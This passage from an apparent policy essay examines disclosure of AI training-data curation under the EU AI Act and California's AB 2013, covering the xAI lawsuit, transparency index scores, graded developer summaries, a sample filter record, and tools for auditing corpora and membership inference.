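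The Commission can also cite the Act itself, since Recital 107 rules out technical detail and the legislature put curation methods in a separate document for regulators. This is a good argument for leaving out thresholds and exact weights, but a weaker one for leaving out reasons, because a reason needn't be technical. A developer could say in one sentence what kind of page its classifier favours and why.

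The omission is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated purposes for the summary. Besides copyright, the Commission's notice mentions data protection, competition, scientific research, non-discrimination, and linguistic and cultural diversity. The Commission suggests that companies could use the summary to assess how diverse the training data is. A list of sources is a poor guide to that diversity if the filters then remove writing by or about some groups at a much higher rate.

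Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) makes the fullest case against the template. Open Future, a European civil-society organisation, had drafted an alternative with the Mozilla Foundation. The Commission adopted the alternative's categories of data source and its list of legitimate interests, but not its level of detail. The alternative would have required technical information about filtering, sampling, annotation and the removal of personal data, detailed enough for research on bias. Open Future predicts that "general descriptions" will be boilerplate, such as a statement that the developer used appropriate state-of-the-art filters. A researcher studying gender bias could not tell from such a statement whether anyone had filtered the text with gender in mind.

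Open Future also wanted separate weighted lists for text, images and video, each covering the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains. The Commission's list has no weights, and developers must compile it "in a representative manner across all modalities", which is ambiguous. If a developer makes a single list by volume, the sites that supplied most of its text might crowd out those that supplied its images, or the reverse, depending on how it measures volume. Open Future blames industry lobbying for the weaker version but doesn't say who lobbied for what.

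Rights-holders have long asked for enough transparency to identify where developers have used their works, according to *How to train your GPAI model*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Slaughter and May. The template doesn't meet that request because it doesn't require developers to list individual works. A large newspaper may find its domain on a developer's list, but it won't learn which articles the developer used. If the articles came through Common Crawl, it may not find even the domain.

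A complete list of the works included would satisfy the newspaper, but a researcher would learn little from it about the values built into the corpus. To judge the selection, the researcher also needs to know which available works the developer rejected and why.

### What regulators may see

Much of the missing information belongs in the technical documentation that Article 53(1)(a) requires. Under Annex XI of the Act, the developer must document the origin of the data, how it obtained and selected the data, the "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. It must also document its key design choices, with "the rationale and assumptions made". On paper, the Act therefore requires developers to explain their choices to a regulator, but not to the public.

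The explanation may be short. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply, contains a form for this documentation. The form recommends about 300 words on how the developer obtained and selected data, 300 on curation, 400 on unsuitable sources, 200 on measures against bias, and 200 on the reasons behind the main choices in training. Three hundred words would be enough to name the steps of the Olmo pipeline, but not to give its thresholds and banned terms. On bias, the developer describes the methods it used "if any", so a developer that never looked for bias can apparently just say so.

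Different readers get different parts of the form:

| Reader | What they can see | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Nearly all of it, including selection, curation, bias and reasons | By asking the developer |
| National authorities | Most of the same items | Through the AI Office, if strictly necessary for their own supervision |
| Companies building on the model | The description of curation, but not of selection, bias or reasons | The developer must offer it |
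| Everyone else | Nothing | The code only encourages developers to consider publishing |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. Developers that don't sign must still provide the documentation in Annex XI, though they may present it differently. The Commission has warned that it may send them more requests for information.

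Officials can't pass on what they read. Article 78 obliges them to protect trade secrets, to request only data that is "strictly necessary", and to delete it when they no longer need it. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this makes the Act favour secrecy, since regulators have to meet a high and undefined standard while a company often needs only to assert that something is confidential. A company could certainly drag out an argument about what is strictly necessary, but Article 53 plainly includes trade secrets among the papers that regulators receive, so a developer can't withhold papers just because they are confidential. The rule does more to keep information from everyone else. If the AI Office thought a blocklist was unreasonable, the people whose pages the list had removed might never find out.

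Article 53(2) exempts developers from the documentation duties, (a) and (b), if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

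The European Commission (2025) interprets "free and open-source" strictly in its July 2025 guidelines. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research, or if it requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Developers may still add narrow safety restrictions and sell optional support.

Open-source developers must still publish the training data summary and have a copyright policy. The Commission's reason is that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. That is true, but it applies equally to the filters, and the exemption means that the developer of a smaller open-weight model need not describe its filters or bias checks to anybody. (What this means for people who build on such models is a question for later.)

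### Deadlines, updates and modified models

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If further training on new data makes the summary out of date, the developer must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

Under Article 111, developers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended other deadlines in this article in 2026 but did not change this one. If the developer of an older model no longer has some of the information, or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, it may omit that information from the summary and justify the omission.

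Open Future worried that developers would stretch the extra two years by presenting new releases as updates of old models. The Commission's guidelines give some grounds for this worry. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that anything the original developer builds on a large pretraining run counts as the same model, however much training it adds. The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to every version of that model. A chatbot released in 2026 could therefore have until 2027 to comply if its developer built it on the same pretraining run as a model that was already on the market in July 2025. A developer that pretrains a new model from scratch gets no such extension.

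Other companies that modify a model follow a different rule. A company becomes responsible for a modified model when its modification significantly changes what the model can do or the risks it poses, and the Commission's guide to when that happens is

C(modification) > ⅓ · C(original)

where C is the amount of computation used for training. For a model of a given size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Somebody modifying Olmo 3 would reach the threshold at around two trillion more. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

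The company has no duties under Article 53 below the threshold, and above it has to describe only the data it added. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today, and describes the rule as mainly for the future. It wanted to spare the many small firms that adapt models from full documentation, which would be a heavy burden for a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of the effect on its values. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government by training it on 6,400 newspaper articles, and a company that did the same and sold the result in Europe would not have to publish a summary of those articles.

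### Powers and fines

For the first year, nobody could enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation described above and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, which can include access to source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with Article 53, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn.

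Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for those cases, but Article 101 sets only one maximum.

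Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced to use these powers. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission plans to rely mostly on persuasion. In its note on the most advanced models, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and says it may use its formal powers where those are not enough.

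The AI Office seems to be a real forum under Bovens's definition of accountability, since it can demand answers and impose penalties. But under Article 53 it judges developers' documentation, so a developer whose word list removes most harmless writing about lesbians complies if it describes its curation accurately. Under Recital 108, the AI Office should also not check the training data work by work for copyright breaches. Only developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the harm their models might do. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the AI Office could in principle question a filter on those grounds if the harm were large enough.

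Not everyone can start the process. Under the Act, companies that build on a model have the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules, and the scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information. The Commission directs rights-holders with copyright disputes to mediation and the national courts. If the clinic suspected that a blocklist had removed its page, it would have no obvious place to complain, because removing the page breaks no rule.

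### California's law and xAI's challenge

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that the public in California can use. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), these developers must post a "high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites, covering twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) notes that the topics include the sources of the data, the dates of collection, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information.

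One of the twelve topics addresses curation more directly than anything in the EU template. Developers must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. This requirement isn't limited to illegal content, and it would seem to apply to xAI if the company did have Grok rewrite its training text. However, the law requires only a high-level answer, and a developer might satisfy it by writing that it filtered the data to improve quality. It doesn't have to publish a word list, a threshold or the weight of each source.

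xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, lists claims under three amendments to the US constitution: the First, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them; the Fifth, which protects private property; and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process.

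CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted writing as its own secret. That is fair for the individual texts, but American law can protect a selection of public material as a trade secret if the selection itself is valuable and unknown to competitors. An outsider would need to see that selection to judge a developer's values, so the more curation matters, the more plausible it is both that the public should know about it and that it is valuable to a rival. xAI's difficulty is that AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, which is much less plausibly a trade secret than the mixture of sources itself.

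On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) adds that this finding covered both the free-speech claim and the other constitutional claims. The ruling leaves the law in force but doesn't settle whether it is constitutional.

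xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of the judge's decision as "flawed from top to bottom". In July, supporters of the law filed briefs on California's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public can find out about AI systems, and that transparency laws can break that monopoly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) has the backing of 28 scholars and civil-society groups. CAIDP expected the court's opinion before the end of 2026. If the judges accept that even a high-level summary gives away too much, no American state could easily require developers to publish their filters and weights.

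## What have developers disclosed?

xAI had published very little about its training data before it sued California. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they had made public about their main model. ("Foundation model" means roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model.) xAI got 14 points out of 100, and only Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did as badly. The average was about 41. IBM came first with 95, the highest score since the index began in 2023.

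### What the index measures

Companies earn one point for each item of information they disclose from a list of 100, 20 of which concern training data. Two members of the team scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more.

| Group | Points | What a company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 12 | How it got the data; the five largest sources of each kind (public, licensed, from users, newly written by people, synthetic); its crawler's name; details of what it paid for licences and labour; what the synthetic data was for |
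| Processing | 3 | Its methods for getting from the data it acquired to the data it trained on; the main purpose of each method; how it carries each one out |
| Properties | 5 | The data's size, languages and subjects; whether a third party has access to it; enough detail for someone else to rebuild it |

Filters come under processing. To earn all three points, a developer that used a blocklist would have to disclose it, give its purpose and explain how it worked. The point for purpose goes further than the EU's training data summary, which doesn't require developers to give reasons for their quality filters. But a short statement might be enough to earn it, and the village clinic would learn very little from "to remove low-quality text" about why its page had disappeared.

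IBM got all three points for processing. Mistral and Midjourney got none, since they scored nothing in the part of the index that covers data, computing power and training methods. The totals that Wan and colleagues report show that Anthropic, Meta and xAI got none either. Anthropic's three points in that part of the index were all for how it acquired its data, and Meta and xAI earned all their points on other items. The totals also show that OpenAI got at most two points for processing and that AI21 Labs got at least two, since it couldn't otherwise have reached its overall score of 66. The other companies' processing scores can't be worked out from the totals.

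Most companies also did badly on the rest of the data items. On average, they earned 31% of the points for data acquisition and 15% for data properties. Eight of the 13 earned no points for data properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

The average score in the 2024 edition was 58, but much of the fall may come from changes to the index. The team kept only nine of the 100 items the same, wrote 55 new ones and altered the other 36, in some cases to stop companies earning points for statements too vague to be useful. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored below the average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

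Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). One company that declined said its staff were too busy. For six companies that didn't submit a report, including Anthropic and xAI, the index's team searched public documents with help from an AI agent.

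The index is good evidence that large companies disclosed little about their data in 2025, but weaker evidence of how disclosure is changing. It leaves out non-profit developers, so the Allen Institute, which published Olmo 3's data and code, doesn't raise the average. It covers the models that companies considered their most important in May 2025, three months before the EU requirement to publish a summary of training data took effect.

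### From five summaries to eighty

The legal duty led to few public summaries of training data at first. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for them and had found five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. In March the press was still reporting that researchers had trouble finding the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the search and publishes its results online.

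| Date | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | no count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August count comes from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after the AI Office gained the power to fine developers. The timing suggests that many developers waited until they had to comply. The December figures come from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the website where it posts its grades.

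The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the number missing more than doubled. Both times, the lab had found a little under two-thirds of the summaries it thought should exist. This is only a rough measure of compliance, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing ones preliminary. Some developers on the list may have until August 2027 to publish, if they built their new model on an old pretraining run. In a similar case that the lab discusses, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and might not have needed a second one if it had built Sol from Luna.

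The list may also be too short. In August, the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and named seven others that had recently released models, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries. In December, Alibaba appeared neither among the developers with a summary nor among those without one.

### How the Dublin researchers grade a summary

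Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary from A+ to F on both transparency and usefulness. They call a summary transparent if it is clear, complete, consistent and correct. It is useful if people can find it, understand it and act on it, for example by asking a developer to stop using their work. The summary for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, got an A+ for transparency but a C+ for usefulness.

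The researchers break these qualities down into 242 checks, only 17 of which concern data processing. Because the template leaves out quality filters, a developer could get an A without explaining why it kept one lawful page and dropped another.

The graders have a stake in the subject because Gahntz works at Mozilla, whose foundation helped draft a more demanding template than the one the Commission adopted. But they assess summaries against the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, not the template they would have preferred.

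By early December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. These are some of the results:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Tencent | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
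| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Eleven summaries got a B+ or better for usefulness. Adobe was the only large company behind any of them, and the others came from small developers and public projects such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. Another 27 summaries got a D+ or worse, including all six of the OpenAI summaries that the lab had graded and all eight of Anthropic's. Chinese developers did not do worse as a group. Tencent and MiniMax both got a C for usefulness, slightly above the American market leaders.

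IBM came first in the transparency index, with every available point for data, but the Dublin lab has found no summary from IBM and lists four of its Granite models as missing one. The lab also lists two models from Writer, which came second in the index. Both companies may have a legal excuse, or may have put their summaries somewhere the lab didn't look. If not, they disclosed a great deal when researchers asked but failed to fill in a much less demanding form. A developer's summary, or the lack of one, is therefore a poor guide to how open it is in general, and other developers' low grades don't prove that they have published nothing elsewhere.

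### What the summaries leave out

Summaries can be hard to find. AI Accountability Lab expected to find each one next to the model's other documentation, but OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. The lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. Google had also written a single document for a whole family of models, even though it had trained them differently.

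Most developers named Common Crawl as a source but didn't say which of its crawls they used. This matters to publishers whose articles are in the older crawls but not the newer ones. No developer listed the websites it crawled itself, although the template requires them to list the largest. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so reliance on Common Crawl can't explain every gap.

The answers about filtering were vague even on illegal content, the only kind of filtering that every developer must describe. According to the lab, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it filtered the data for that model at all. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse. Anthropic was similarly vague about dates, writing that "some data was collected up to" a certain day, which leaves open when it collected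 the rest.

The Apertus team, by contrast, has published its rule for removing the pages of sites that block AI crawlers. A site owner can apply that rule to their own robots.txt file to work out whether their pages should have been removed. The clinic could not do the same with a statement that Microsoft may have used a filter.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received them and calls them the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer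 whose firm represents developers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Some of the requests did concern missing summaries. In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. She didn't say how many fell into each group or name any companies. In *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, stressed that these were so far only requests for information.

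The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security after a series of incidents at large AI laboratories. It asked how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request to a developer that doesn't answer, and that the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A week after the requests went out, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

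This is the first sign that developers will have to answer to someone for what they publish about their data. But as far as Virkkunen has described them, the data questions cover whether a developer filled in the form and respects copyright, not how it filters. Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool. This may give the clinic a way to complain, though a developer that filters out its page still breaks no rule.

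### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

Fear of copyright suits probably explains much of developers' silence, since naming a disputed source gives its owner evidence for a claim. Wan and colleagues say the lawsuits discourage disclosure, and note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one of them, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In August the Dublin lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

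The public has little reason to accept legal risk as a justification for secrecy, because one purpose of the summary is to help rights-holders enforce their claims. The risk is also mainly a reason to hide sources, since a developer would seldom increase it by explaining what its quality classifier treats as good writing. It does explain why voluntary disclosure tends to fail, because a company that publishes its sources while its competitors don't may be the only one sued. A duty that applies to all of them is therefore fairer to the companies as well.

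Trade secrecy is a better reason for developers to withhold their filters. IBM told the index team that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters had cost about $10 million. Data processing accounted for $4 million of that, twice the cost of the final pretraining run. If other developers divide their spending even roughly the same way, one that publishes its filters gives competitors the result of a large investment.

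OpenAI described GPT-3's quality filter in 2020, and what followed offers evidence both for and against disclosure. *The Pile* adopted the same rule, as a company worried about trade secrets would expect. But the description also let Gururangan and colleagues rebuild the classifier and test it on student newspapers, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done if the company had kept the method secret. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its lead by publishing, but it has since become much less open, as its score in the index shows.

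Wan and colleagues argue that secrecy is largely a choice. If market conditions forced companies to keep their data secret, IBM would be unlikely to score 34 out of 34 on data, computing power and methods while Mistral scored zero. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses earned on average about five times as many of these points as the others, according to Stanford CRFM. Business customers may ask more questions than people who use a chatbot at home. But IBM was not competing to have the most capable model, so it may have had less to lose. Its example shows that a commercial developer can publish its methods, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic could do so with as little harm to their business.

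A developer could also argue that people would manipulate a filter if they knew how it worked. Suppose a developer announces that its classifier favours pages that read like helpful answers to questions. A propagandist can then have a language model rewrite government press releases in that style, and more of them will get into the next corpus. The worry is reasonable, given how much Chinese state media already appears in open training data without such rewriting.

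Secrecy, however, gives limited protection against this. The selection methods for FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo 3 are already public, and a manipulator could reasonably guess that other developers favour similar pages. The case for secrecy is strongest for exact word lists and thresholds that a developer will use again. It is much weaker for the reasons behind a filter or the kinds of page it removed, and it doesn't justify withholding anything from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Companies have found a workable level of detail on a more sensitive subject, how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both publish enough about this protection to earn the point for it.

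The best reply to the complaint that disclosure takes too much work is that small developers have done it well. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have far fewer staff than Microsoft or Google, but their summaries got some of the highest grades. Blankvoort and colleagues also conclude that developers can produce good summaries with the existing template.

These developers may find it easier to be open for other reasons. The Apertus team had removed pages whose owners refuse AI crawlers, so it had less to fear from naming its sources. Public projects don't have investors who expect them to protect a lead over competitors, and some exist partly to show that an open model is possible. Their summaries therefore don't show that a company could disclose as much without risking lawsuits or revealing trade secrets. But they make it hard for a company with thousands of employees to argue that listing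 the websites it crawled would take too much time.

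## What should a record of the choices contain, and can outsiders check it?

Researchers have proposed fuller records than the EU's training data summary, and a few of these records would give the village clinic some information about why its page disappeared.

### What the main proposals ask for

Electronic components come with a datasheet that describes how they behave and what they are for. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset should have one. Their questions range from who paid for the dataset to who will maintain it. They ask how the creators processed the data (including any removal of documents), whether they kept the raw data, and whether their software is available. They also ask whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger set and, if not, why. But they don't ask why the creators chose a particular filter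 or whose documents it removed.

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed Data Statements to document collections of language. One field, the "curation rationale", records the reasons for choosing the data, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes as the decisions and assumptions behind choosing a source and selecting from it. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) lists the other fields, most of which concern the language itself, the speakers and the people who labelled the data. A developer could fill these in for a few hundred interviews but could hardly do so for three billion web pages by unknown authors.

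*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Google's Data Cards, a shorter format, as documentation for teams. Gebru and colleagues mention them as an example of recording less to fit a team's existing routine, so a card may reveal little about filters. The Data Provenance Initiative traces where datasets come from and their terms of use. People can search its Data Provenance Explorer, a catalogue based on a large audit, for fine-tuning datasets with permissive licences. That helps developers avoid lawsuits, but a licence record doesn't show what a filter removed.

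Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) make the most demanding proposal on filters in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, which came out of a 2024 meeting of 30 researchers and practitioners held by Mozilla and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. They ask developers to state the values behind their filters, say what they mean by "high-quality data", and give a rationale for every filtering step. They also ask developers to consider side effects, such as a word list that removes medical articles, and to give people a way to report problems.

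Dataset creators tend to skip the parts of the record about filters. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators of datasets in public repositories most often described the data's uses and motivation, and least often how they had collected and processed it. Gebru and colleagues found that product teams avoided legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread the questions through the form. Creators can write a Data Statement years later, but by then they may have forgotten or lost much of what it should contain. A developer should therefore write down its reasons when it chooses the filter.

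### A filter record for an invented corpus

In a hypothetical example, a corpus holds 950,000 documents by people in group A and 50,000 by people in group B. A quality filter removes 5% of A's documents and 15% of B's.

| | Before | Removed | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 950,000 | 47,500 | 902,500 | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Group B | 50,000 | 7,500 | 42,500 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
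| Both | 1,000,000 | 55,000 | 945,000 | 100% | 100% |

The developer could truthfully report that its filter removed 5.5% of the documents. That figure is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 15% = 5.5%

Group B is so small that its losses barely affect the overall removal rate, which would have been only 9.75% even if the filter had removed every one of B's documents. The fall in B's share of the corpus, from 5.0% to 4.5%, also looks trivial, even though B lost documents at three times A's rate. These losses compound, so after three filters in a row with the same removal rates, B's share would be 3.6%.

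Group B's pages might contain more spam, so the gap doesn't prove that the filter is bad. To find out, somebody has to read a sample of what the filter removed. Suppose 10% of A's removed documents and 60% of B's turn out to be harmless and useful. The filter has then wrongly removed 4,750 documents by A, or 0.5% of everything A wrote, and 4,500 by B, or 9% of everything B wrote.

A useful record of this filter might look like this (the entries are invented too):

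| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To remove advertising and pages without information |
| Reference examples | 200,000 encyclopedia articles as good text, random web pages as bad |
| Threshold | Removes pages that score below 0.20 |
| Removals by group | A 5%, B 15%; of 200 removed documents read from each group, 10% and 60% were harmless and useful |
| Alternatives tried | A threshold of 0.10 removed 3% and 6%, and test scores fell by 0.2 points |
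| Person responsible | The head of data quality, who approved the filter on 3 March |
| Route for complaint | A form where site owners can look up an address and get an answer within 30 days |

The row on alternatives probably matters most in a dispute, because the developer could otherwise say that some loss was unavoidable. The row lets anybody see that the developer accepted an extra nine points of loss for group B in return for 0.2 points on a test, and ask whether that was worth it. The reference examples help to explain the gap, since B's writers may not write like an encyclopedia. The record has to name someone who can answer questions about the choice. If the developer borrowed the filter, that is the person who decided to borrow it.

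Some existing documents come close to parts of this record. Gebru and colleagues ask what the finished dataset contains, which here would show B's 4.5% but not its losses. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) has creators state how many hours of speech they collected, how many they included, and why the two differ. One precedent for handling complaints is AmIinTheStack, listed in the Allen Institute's *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models*. It lets programmers check whether The Stack, an open corpus of computer code, contains their work and opt out of future versions. The clinic would instead need a way to find out that its page is missing and ask for it back.

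Removals by group are the hardest field to fill in accurately. Gebru and colleagues note that creators often don't know people's demographic details, sometimes for privacy reasons, and the dialect labels used to study C4 were very unreliable. Label errors can hide a difference in removal rates between groups. If a third of the documents labelled B were really by A, and the errors were unrelated to the filter, the measured removal rate for B would be 11.7% instead of 15%. A developer should therefore report how it assigned the labels and how often they were wrong. If it has no usable labels, it can run the filter on text of known origin, as Gururangan and colleagues did with school newspapers.

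### Searching an open corpus

A developer could fill in every field in the record and still get the facts wrong. Gebru and colleagues say they don't intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. Outsiders can check the record most easily when the developer has published its corpus, because anyone can then search it.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a model's answers with everything the model was trained on. For the largest Olmo 2 model, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

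1. In advance, the system sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. When somebody submits an answer, it looks up the text that starts at each position in the answer. The longest match is always next to the place where that text would stand in the sorted list, so a single lookup finds it.
2. It keeps the matches whose tokens are jointly the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
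3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match.
4. It merges matches that overlap.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

The slow part of the tracing takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it did poorly at tracing code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed.

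The same kind of index can show that something was left out. If the clinic searches for a distinctive sentence from its page and finds nothing, the corpus doesn't contain that sentence. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that Olmo 2 had not been trained on, so they searched all of its pretraining and midtraining data for shared passages of at least 40 words and dropped 156 candidates. The search could still have missed a close paraphrase. For some kinds of text, it is hard to define "left out". When Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, looked for unseen research papers from one large archive, every candidate shared too many short word sequences with the training data to count as unseen.

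An empty search result doesn't show why a page is missing, because the crawler may never have fetched it. To find out, the clinic would have to look for the page in the raw crawl, which it can do if the developer used Common Crawl, and then run the developer's published filters on it. The clinic would still have to trust the developer that the published corpus is the one the model was trained on.

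### Testing the model for traces of a text

Most commercial developers keep their corpora private, so outsiders can check them only by testing the models. If a model completes a distinctive passage word for word, as commercial models did with phrases from Chinese state media, its developer almost certainly trained it on that text. If the model can't complete the passage, that is only weak evidence that the text was left out, because models don't memorise most of what they are trained on.

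Membership tests look for a weaker trace. Training on a document slightly raises the probability that the model assigns to its words. Some documents are easy to predict anyway, so the better tests compare the model with a reference model that hasn't seen the document:

score(d) = log p(d | model) − log p(d | reference model)

A high score suggests that the developer trained on document d. Researchers usually report a test's AUC, which is the probability that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

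Some early results were misleadingly good. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after 2023 as documents outside the training data, so it measured how easily a program can tell old articles from new ones. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that a program that only counted words, without using the model, caught 94.7% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that the tests barely beat guessing in fairer comparisons. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models and still got an AUC below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests on Olmo 2, and the best reached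 0.68.

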